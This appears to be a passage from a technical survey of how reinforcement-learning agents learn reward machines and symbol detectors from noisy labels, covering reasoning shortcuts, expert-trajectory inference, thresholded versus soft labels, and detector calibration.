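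The agents were tested on eight tasks in two classes. The first class requires visiting items, in a fixed order or in any order, and the second also requires avoiding certain items. Over five runs of 10,000 episodes per task, the agents earned more reward than a recurrent network without a machine, and nearly as much as an agent with the true labels, especially in the map version. The recurrent network often stopped improving early, mostly on the tasks with items to avoid. Umili and colleagues measured reward but not the detector's accuracy, and high reward doesn't imply that the detector has learned the right names.

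### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe and the gem in any order. A detector that labels every pickaxe "gem" and every gem "pickaxe" still predicts every reward correctly, because swapping the two doesn't change the machine's rewards. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys such *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model gets the right outputs from symbols with the wrong meanings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the only training label for two handwritten digits is their sum, 3, a network can read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1.

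Let $\alpha$ map each symbol in $P$ to a symbol in $P$, possibly itself. For a given reward machine, $\alpha$ is a shortcut if it changes at least one symbol and the machine gives the same rewards on every observed string before and after the replacement. Five symbols allow $5^5=3{,}125$ maps. In the pickaxe-and-gem task, the two items can keep or swap their names (2 ways), and the door, the lava and the empty cell can each take any of the three names the task ignores (27 ways). So 54 maps fit all possible data, and only the one that leaves every symbol unchanged is correct.

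The table gives the published counts for all eight tasks, with the items written as $a$ to $d$. The factors show where each count comes from.

| Task | Maps that fit all possible data |
|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ in any order | 54 (2 × 27) |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ in any order | 24 (6 × 4) |
| $a$, then $b$ | 27 (1 × 27) |
| $a$, then $b$; $c$ at any time | 4 (1 × 4) |
| $a$ and $b$ in any order; avoid $c$ | 8 (2 × 4) |
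| $a$ and $b$ in any order; avoid $c$ and $d$ | 8 (2 × 4) |
| $a$, then $b$; avoid $c$ | 4 (1 × 4) |
| $a$, then $b$; avoid $c$ and $d$ | 4 (1 × 4) |

A fixed order removes the swap, so tasks that are harder for the agent can be easier for the detector. In tasks with two items to avoid, a detector can give both items the same name without losing any reward. Marconato and colleagues' description of these shortcuts as renamings that keep all relevant symbols distinct is therefore not quite right for those tasks.

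Umili and colleagues call these shortcuts *unremovable*, since even complete data from the task would leave them in place. The obvious way to find them is to apply each map to the machine and test whether the result is equivalent to the original. Their algorithm is faster because it discards most maps early:

1. It starts with every map as a candidate and tests each on all strings of one symbol.
2. It drops a map as soon as the machine's outputs differ between a string and its renamed version. Longer strings can't rescue a map that has failed on a shorter one.
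3. It extends the remaining strings by one symbol and tests again. It doesn't extend a string if the original and the renamed version have both reached states that the machine can never leave. It also skips a new symbol that leaves both versions in the states they were already in.
4. It stops when there is nothing left to extend, and returns the surviving maps.

This took an average of 0.6 seconds on the first class of tasks, compared with 435 for the obvious method, and 0.2 seconds on the second, compared with 400. The speed-up on individual tasks ranged from about 650 to 2,400 times. But the algorithm still starts from every possible map, and there would be 387 million of them for OfficeWorld's eight propositions plus an empty symbol. The count it produces is also a minimum for any real agent, because if an agent never steps on lava, for instance, nothing in its data prevents the detector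 from giving lava any name.

A swap is harmless as long as the task stays the same. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the detector for a new task such as "pickaxe before gem", or reads its output to find out what the agent has done.

### Confident detectors with the wrong names

The rewards don't determine which item is the pickaxe, so a calibrated detector would give each name a probability of 0.5, but training penalizes this. Suppose the agent visits both items and succeeds, and the detector outputs 0.5 for "pickaxe" and 0.5 for "gem" each time. After the first visit, the belief is split evenly between "has visited the pickaxe" and "has visited the gem". On the second visit, each half of the belief moves to success with probability 0.5, so the machine predicts success with probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A detector that labels one item "pickaxe" and the other "gem" with certainty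 has a loss of 0, whichever item gets which name.

The belief update treats the two readings as independent and keeps a separate probability for each step, so it can't express the correct belief, which is that either both names are right or both are swapped. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the general effect, in which a model that assumes independence commits to one of several indistinguishable meanings without evidence for it. Marconato and colleagues report that in practice models tend to be very confident even about symbols they have learned wrongly. So a probability of 0.99 from a detector trained this way may mean only that the detector has converged on one naming, which could be wrong.

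One remedy they describe, a method called bears, trains 5 to 10 detectors and pushes them toward different shortcuts. The detectors agree on symbols whose meaning the task determines and disagree on the others. To use this method with a reward machine, the learner would have to keep a separate belief for each detector and average only the final forecasts. Averaging the readings at each step would bring back the two probabilities of 0.5 and the wrong forecast they produce.

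### More tasks, or a few labels

Training one detector on several tasks can remove shortcuts, because a wrong naming of the symbols must then fit every task. This works only if the extra task treats the confused symbols differently. If the detector swaps pickaxe and gem, adding the task "pickaxe before gem" rules out the swap, but adding "pickaxe and gem in any order, then the door" does not.

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) tried this with 10,000 known tasks and a single detector. The agent received 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The items moved to new random cells in every episode. Pannacci and colleagues point out that with the fixed layout of the earlier experiments, recognising a symbol amounts to recognising a single image.

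In a Minecraft-like grid, the detector's accuracy converged within a million frames, about 5% of a training run. The agents earned almost the same reward as agents given the true labels (an average of 0.990 against 0.992 on tasks with an item to avoid). In FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured zones, accuracy exceeded 95%. The remaining errors on tasks without an item to avoid came from the difficulty of judging whether the agent was close enough to a zone.

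Every agent failed the FlatWorld tasks with a zone to avoid, including the one with true labels, which averaged a reward of 0.002. The detector still passed 95% accuracy on these tasks, so this time reward would have understated what it had learned.

These results measure accuracy, not calibration. While acting, the agent uses the detector's most likely symbol at each step, so it uses the probabilities only to train the detector. The detector trains mostly on episodes that ended in success or failure. The agent keeps an episode without reward only if the detector's labels wrongly implied that the task had been completed or failed. This selection gives the detector more informative examples, but it changes how often events occur in the training data, which could bias the probabilities for ambiguous observations.

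A few labels can also break the tie. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image for each symbol, and the detector classifies new images by their similarity to the labelled ones. A single labelled pickaxe would rule out the swap with the gem. According to Marconato and colleagues, this kind of method depends on images of the same thing forming a recognisable cluster, which may not happen in cluttered scenes.

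### When both are unknown

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) start with the detector's weights, the transition matrices and the output matrix all unknown, and use gradient descent to fit them jointly to the observed rewards. The designer chooses only the number of symbols and the number of states.

If neither the detector nor the machine is fixed in advance, the names of the symbols and states are arbitrary. Swapping two symbols in the detector and the corresponding matrices in the machine leaves every prediction unchanged. With five symbols and five states, one of them fixed as the start, each solution has $120\times24=2{,}880$ equivalent versions. This is harmless, because a few labelled observations are enough to restore the names afterwards. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and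 colleagues, 2025) accordingly counts a model as correct if each learned symbol corresponds to one true symbol and the learned rules are equivalent to undoing the renaming and then applying the true rules.

They call the harmful cases *joint reasoning shortcuts*. In these, the model fits every training example, but its symbols, its rules or both are wrong in a way that renaming the symbols would not fix. In their example, a model must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs never put an even digit before an odd one. The model can learn to recognise only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 when an even digit comes before an odd one.

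An agent could make a similar mistake if it entered the mail room only on its way to a coffee machine next door. A detector that fired in the mail room instead of at the coffee machine could then predict the outcome of every episode, and renaming would not correct it.

Bortolotti and colleagues find that the number of joint shortcuts can grow exponentially, and that remedies that work when the rules are known often fail when the rules must be learned. Even labelling the symbols may not be enough, because the detector can become accurate while the learned rules remain wrong. This happens partly because training tends to favour rules simpler than the true ones.

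Dewidar and Umili tested their method on the same map and image versions of the grid and the same two classes of tasks, with five random seeds. They supplied the true number of symbols, five, and allowed either 5 or 30 states. Their agents generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with items to avoid, where a mistake brings an immediate penalty. Results were similar for coordinates and images.

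All of this evidence is training reward. It shows that the learned machine gives the policy useful memory, but not that it is the true machine, and it may often not have been. Rewards were almost the same with 5 states as with 30, but one task in the set-up Dewidar and Umili replicate is to visit three items in any order, which a machine needs eight states to represent correctly. Comparing the learned machines with the true ones, after matching up the names, would have settled the question. Dewidar and Umili list the assumption that the number of symbols is known as a limitation, since an agent in a new environment wouldn't know it.

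The method also discourages soft labels. Dewidar and Umili apply the temperature to the detector's output as well as to the machine's matrices, to push each reading towards a single symbol. Training could shrink the detector's scores to compensate, but it doesn't have to, because a weaker transition in the machine can account for the same uncertainty.

### Learning from an expert's behaviour

Rewards give little information about symbols. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn from an expert who already performs the task well, without using rewards. They assume that the learner knows how the environment works and can look up the probability of each of the expert's actions after any history of positions. The learner sees no labels or machine states.

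If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, the machine must have been in different states. In a warehouse, for example, an expert standing in the same aisle heads for the pickup point before collecting an item and for the drop-off point afterwards. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint. A SAT solver then looks for a label for every cell and a set of transitions that together satisfy all the constraints.

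Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no further constraints, where $|S|$ is the number of cells and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. Together with the agent's position, they have at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ joint states, so a longer history must repeat one, and removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves the final joint state unchanged. For a 4-by-4 grid and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but 9 steps were enough in both of their tasks.

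In the warehouse task, with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, the solver found 12 solutions, which differed only in their names. In the second task, patrolling four rooms in order, it found 36, from 6 ways to name the machine states and 6 ways to name the labels. In both tasks, the method therefore recovered the true machine and the true labelling of the cells, up to renaming. This is not guaranteed in general, because observed behaviour cannot distinguish labelled machines that are *policy-equivalent*, meaning that they lead the expert to behave identically after every history.

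The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and at 9 steps the patrol task already gave 414 million constraints, taking up about 25 gigabytes. The active version of the method starts from short histories and queries the expert's behaviour only on the pairs of histories likely to be most informative. To find these pairs, it samples some of the remaining candidates and looks for pairs that split them evenly, with half predicting the same machine state for both histories and half predicting different states. If the expert then behaves differently after the two histories, about half of the candidates are ruled out. With 200 sampled candidates, only the 36 correct solutions were left by depth 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. The active version needed about 292,000 constraints and half the computing time. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average.

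This is better evidence of recovery than any of the reward-based experiments provide, but it comes from much better data. The expert can already recognise the events, and the learner compares exact action probabilities in a grid of 16 cells, each with one definite label. Action probabilities estimated from finitely many episodes would almost always differ slightly, even when the machine was in the same state. A learner that treated every difference as a constraint would soon rule out the true machine, much as one false coffee detection ruled it out for learners that must fit every episode. Shehab and colleagues leave robustness to such errors, and learning labels from images, to future work.

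## Comparing probabilities with thresholded labels

One wrong constraint is enough to make a learner fail if it must satisfy all of them. To guard against this, the learner can either keep the detector's probabilities or use hard labels and leave some episodes unexplained. An experiment that isolates the contribution of the probabilities must change only the labels, and few experiments have come close to doing so.

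### A threshold inside Prob-IRM

Parać and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024 and repeated it in 2026 with neural-network policies. Both used the Coffee task with noisy coffee, office and decoration sensors, each with a detection posterior of 0.8. The agents ran Prob-IRM, but a threshold turned every soft label into a hard one, and the agent followed a single machine state instead of a belief over states. The agents performed well with a threshold of 0.7 but couldn't learn a reward machine with a threshold of 0.9.

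The result follows because a yes-or-no sensor produces only two probabilities for its proposition. On a map with two coffee machines, one coffee sensor gives a posterior of 0.8 when it fires and about 0.0001 when it is silent. Any threshold between these values reproduces the raw detections, so 0.7, 0.5 and 0.01 all give the same labels. Any threshold above 0.8 discards every detection. All traces are then empty, whether the agent succeeded, failed or ran out of time, and no reward machine can distinguish them.

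Parać and colleagues conclude that thresholding requires precise knowledge of the posterior or careful tuning. The test supports a weaker claim, because the usual threshold of 0.5 would also have worked. That threshold would have failed for a sensor with a posterior below 0.5, such as the office sensor that is right 99% of the time but has a posterior of 0.48. They add that belief updating needs no such knowledge. But soft labels are posteriors, and in these experiments they came from the sensors' true error rates. An agent that knew those rates could also set a suitable threshold.

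With a threshold of 0.7, Prob-IRM seems to have learned a useful machine from hard labels that contained errors. The 2024 paper attributes this success to the threshold identifying every proposition correctly, but that can't be right, since one detection in five is false at a posterior of 0.8.

Rounding may have made the search easier. To give a posterior of 0.8, a coffee sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time. It therefore almost never misses real coffee, and the raw detections from a successful episode nearly always include it. When Prob-IRM samples from the soft labels instead, a fifth of the samples omit an episode's only coffee detection, which favours a machine that ignores coffee.

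In the earlier example with equal weight on successful and incomplete episodes, soft labels at 0.8 favour the correct machine only if at least 18% of the incomplete samples show an office visit with no coffee detection. With the raw detections, about 0.5% is enough. A learner that used the logarithmic score would not have the same disadvantage.

A detector with graded scores would make a better test, because no single threshold preserves the difference between a coffee sighting at 0.55 and one at 0.95. In another test, Parac and colleagues used trained linear classifiers, which can produce graded scores, as sensors, but they didn't run a thresholded agent there.

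A comparison at a posterior of 0.5 would also be informative. In the 2024 experiments with only the coffee sensor noisy, agents learned the Coffee task at this level about as well as agents with the handwritten machine, even though half of all coffee detections were false. Those runs weren't compared with runs on thresholded labels either. With all three sensors noisy, a setting where the probabilities might have mattered most, Prob-IRM's runs at 0.5 timed out.

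### What the comparison with ISA measures

Parac and colleagues also compared Prob-IRM on all six tasks with ISA, which takes hard labels directly from the sensors and must fit every example. ISA generally did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. The drop was larger on CoffeeMail than on Coffee, and ISA no longer converged on VisitABCD.

ISA failed on RGBC even with perfect sensors, although it had worked in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their training set-up, which collects many episodes in parallel and checks for contradictions only after each batch. ISA then receives all the contradictory episodes at once, and the solver times out. The same set-up may have worsened ISA's results under noise. A training batch has 32,768 steps, in which a coffee sensor with a posterior of 0.8 raises about 150 false alarms.

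The larger problem is that ISA differs from Prob-IRM in both its labels and its tolerance of errors. The thresholding test helps to separate the two:

| | Must fit every example | May leave examples unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | ISA: much worse under noise | Prob-IRM with a 0.7 threshold: does well on Coffee |
| Soft labels | Not tested | Prob-IRM: does well on Coffee |

The untested combination would fail almost immediately if the learner sampled traces as Prob-IRM does. A successful episode with a doubtful coffee detection would produce some samples of the form {office}, labelled as successes. An agent that walked to the office without coffee would produce the same trace labelled as incomplete, and no reward machine could fit both labels.

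With hard labels, a tolerant learner succeeded on the harder version of Coffee, which has three noisy sensors, while ISA, a strict learner, had trouble with just one. Switching the tolerant learner from hard to soft labels made no comparable difference. Tolerance therefore probably accounts for much of the gap between ISA and Prob-IRM on this task.

This inference is limited because Prob-IRM also balances the outcomes, generates examples from its current machine and searches on a different schedule, and any of these could have helped the thresholded agents. Coffee is also the easiest of the tasks. Nobody has reported how the thresholded version performs on VisitABCD, where an agent needs four detections in the right order.

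Other comparisons have similar limits. *DeepDFA* compares a tolerant learner given soft symbols with a strict learner given rounded ones, so it has the same confound as the comparison with ISA. Verginis and colleagues also round their estimates, but only after repeated readings have made most of them nearly certain.

### Return and the recovered machine

All of Prob-IRM's comparisons measure *return*, the total reward in an episode, but a wrong machine can produce a higher return than the right one. For example, Parac and colleagues found that on Coffee with all three sensors noisy, agents with a learned machine got a higher return than agents with the correct handwritten one.

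The cause was that false belief built up more slowly in the learned machine. Suppose an agent has picked up coffee, with a detection at 0.8, and is walking to the office. If the office sensor fires by mistake, also at 0.8, the correct machine's belief in success rises to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 and ends the episode before the agent arrives. On a map with one office, such a sensor raises a false alarm about once every 429 steps, which would cut short about 11% of 50-step walks.

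A machine could gain a similar advantage by omitting part of the task. Under the correct machine, a single decoration alarm at 0.8 puts most of the belief on failure and ends the episode. Under a machine without the decoration rule, the alarm would have no effect, and the omission would not hurt an agent whose route happened to avoid decorations.

This affects the thresholding test because it used the same task and the same three noisy sensors. Even if the thresholded and soft-label agents had earned identical returns, one group could have learned the correct machine far more often. Parac and colleagues also define the reported return as the undiscounted return without shaping rewards, but they don't specify whether it comes from the environment or from the belief-based rewards used in training. If it comes from the belief-based rewards, inflated belief could raise the reported return as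 well.

Neither version of the paper reports how many learned machines matched the true one, and the 2024 abstract describes the learned machines as "potentially imperfect". Those released with the 2026 paper could be checked against the true machines without new training. A program would start both machines in their initial states and follow every possible label in parallel. The machines would differ if it reached a pair of states in which only one machine had accepted or only one had rejected. A learned machine with up to 12 states and the four-state Coffee machine have at most 48 pairs of states, so the check would take almost no time.

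It would be worth running the check twice, first with all 256 labels and then with only the labels that can occur on the training maps. A machine that passes only the second run has learned everything it could from the environment. Since the release covers all the experiments, the check should also work for the agents with a threshold of 0.7.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measure structural recovery, but for machines that a language model wrote from a task description. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine gave the same outcome as the reference machine on every trace, and the other six machines were malformed. When the model received the reference propositions instead of inventing its own, all 120 machines were correct. The language model didn't infer these machines from traces, so the results don't show how soft labels affect learning, but they show that structural recovery is practical to report.

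### When rounding costs little and when it costs much

How much a learner loses by rounding depends on the detector, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the learner must decide which of two events, A or B, earns the reward. In each episode the detector gives independent, calibrated probabilities for both events, and the agent earns the reward exactly when A occurs. One learner uses the probabilities directly, while the other rounds them at 0.5 but knows how often the rounded labels are wrong and accounts for it. Both use the logarithmic score to compare a reward machine that rewards A with one that rewards B.

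The table gives the average evidence for the correct machine in bits per episode, and the number of episodes needed to collect ten bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Each detector outputs the listed values equally often.

| Detector's outputs | Soft labels | Rounded labels | Episodes needed (soft, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25, 25 |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.97, 0.99 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 4, 4 |
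| 0.05, 0.45, 0.55, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 10, 25 |

The first detector is often wrong, but rounding loses no information because the detector has only two outputs. Once the learner accounts for a quarter of the labels being wrong, the hard label is as informative as the probability. Prob-IRM's thresholding test also uses a two-output detector, so it can't show a benefit from soft labels if the hard-label learner handles errors well.

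The second detector's outputs are all close to 0 or 1, so rounding them loses only about 4% of the evidence. Experiments by Parac, Ardon and colleagues with known reward machines fit this pattern. In a 3D environment where agents collect coloured objects, the vision-language model labelled the images reliably. On all four tasks, agents that treated its labels as correct had success rates within 0.03 of those of agents given the true labels.

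With the third detector, rounding more than doubles the number of episodes needed. Rounding gives 0.55 and 0.95 the same weight, so the nearly uninformative readings weaken the evidence from the informative ones. A learner with soft labels gets most of its evidence from the readings at 0.05 and 0.95.

Even this difference may not matter when data are plentiful, because an agent that collects thousands of episodes would find the right event from any of these detectors. It matters when the evidence is rare. If only 1% of episodes reveal whether a rule about decorations exists, an agent using the third detector would need about 1,000 episodes with soft labels and 2,500 with rounded ones.

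In two cases, though, more episodes can't make up for rounding. If a sensor's detections all fall below the threshold, the event disappears from the data. And if a learner tolerates no errors, it will reject the true machine after one wrong label that contradicts it. When 2% of episodes contain such a label, the chance that the first 50 contain none is only 36%, and it keeps falling as episodes accumulate.

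The calculation also favors the hard-label learner by supplying the error rate, which in practice the learner would have to estimate along with the machine. A differentiable automaton might encode the label errors in its transition strengths, as happened when a transition that should have had strength 1 settled at 0.65.

### Overconfidence and linked errors

Soft labels are useful only to the extent that the probabilities are right. Suppose the detector with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 reports 0.02 and 0.98 instead. The hard labels don't change. But when one of the readings for A and B is high, the other is low, and the outcome agrees with A, the soft-label learner multiplies the odds in favour of A by 49 instead of the correct 3.

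Once A is two such episodes ahead, the learner computes odds of 2,401 to 1, but the correct odds are 9 to 1. If it stops whenever either event is two ahead, it will choose the wrong machine one time in ten while estimating the risk at less than one in 2,000. A learner with hard labels and a well-estimated error rate would compute 9 to 1 and continue collecting data, so rounding can be safer when the detector is overconfident.

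Rounding can also be more accurate than belief updating when errors are correlated across steps. If the mining robot digs repeatedly in the cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, belief updating raises its estimate that the robot has gold to 0.66 by the third dig. Rounding always predicts that the robot has no gold, and from the third dig on, its prediction of 0 is closer to the correct 0.3. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* found that, with known machines, belief updating did better than rounding in Traffic Light but worse in Kitchen.

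Tolerating label errors doesn't solve this problem either. A tolerant learner can treat scattered errors as noise because no small machine explains them. But if a camera mistakes the same water cooler for a coffee machine in every episode, the errors form a regular pattern, and the learner may add an edge to fit them because the better fit outweighs the penalty for a larger machine. Soft labels would help only if the detector gave the cooler a suitably low probability of being a coffee machine and the learner didn't treat each new observation of it as independent evidence.

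### Experiments on calibration

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) studies planning, in which a system works out a sequence of actions from symbols it has detected. The paper's convergence guarantee for planning depends on calibration, because the system uses confidence thresholds that become unreliable when the probabilities are wrong. On about 10,000 predictions, its detector had an expected calibration error of 0.073, a largest gap in any one bin of 0.142, and a Brier score of 0.089. The guarantee's dependence on calibration is a reason to care about calibration, but it concerns planning rather than learning which sequence of events a task rewards.

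*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) drops the assumption that symbols are independent. The paper tests its method on digit problems built so that the data can't determine what each symbol means, and on a driving task in which a model predicts the permitted actions from a dashcam image. Its symbol probabilities were much better calibrated than those of methods that assume independence, and better than those of bears, which trains several detectors to disagree. Because the rules were given, the results don't show how calibration affects the rules a learner would find.

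No published experiment seems to have varied a detector's calibration and counted how often the learner recovered the true machine. Temperature scaling is a simple way to do this, because it changes the probabilities but not the hard labels at a threshold of 0.5. An experimenter could take a calibrated detector with graded scores, divide the scores by different temperatures, and train the same tolerant learner on the soft labels at each temperature and once on the hard labels. The hard-label recovery rate would be a fixed baseline. If the soft-label rate was above it at a temperature of 1 but fell below it as the detector became more overconfident, the crossing point would measure how much miscalibration it takes for soft labels to lose their advantage.
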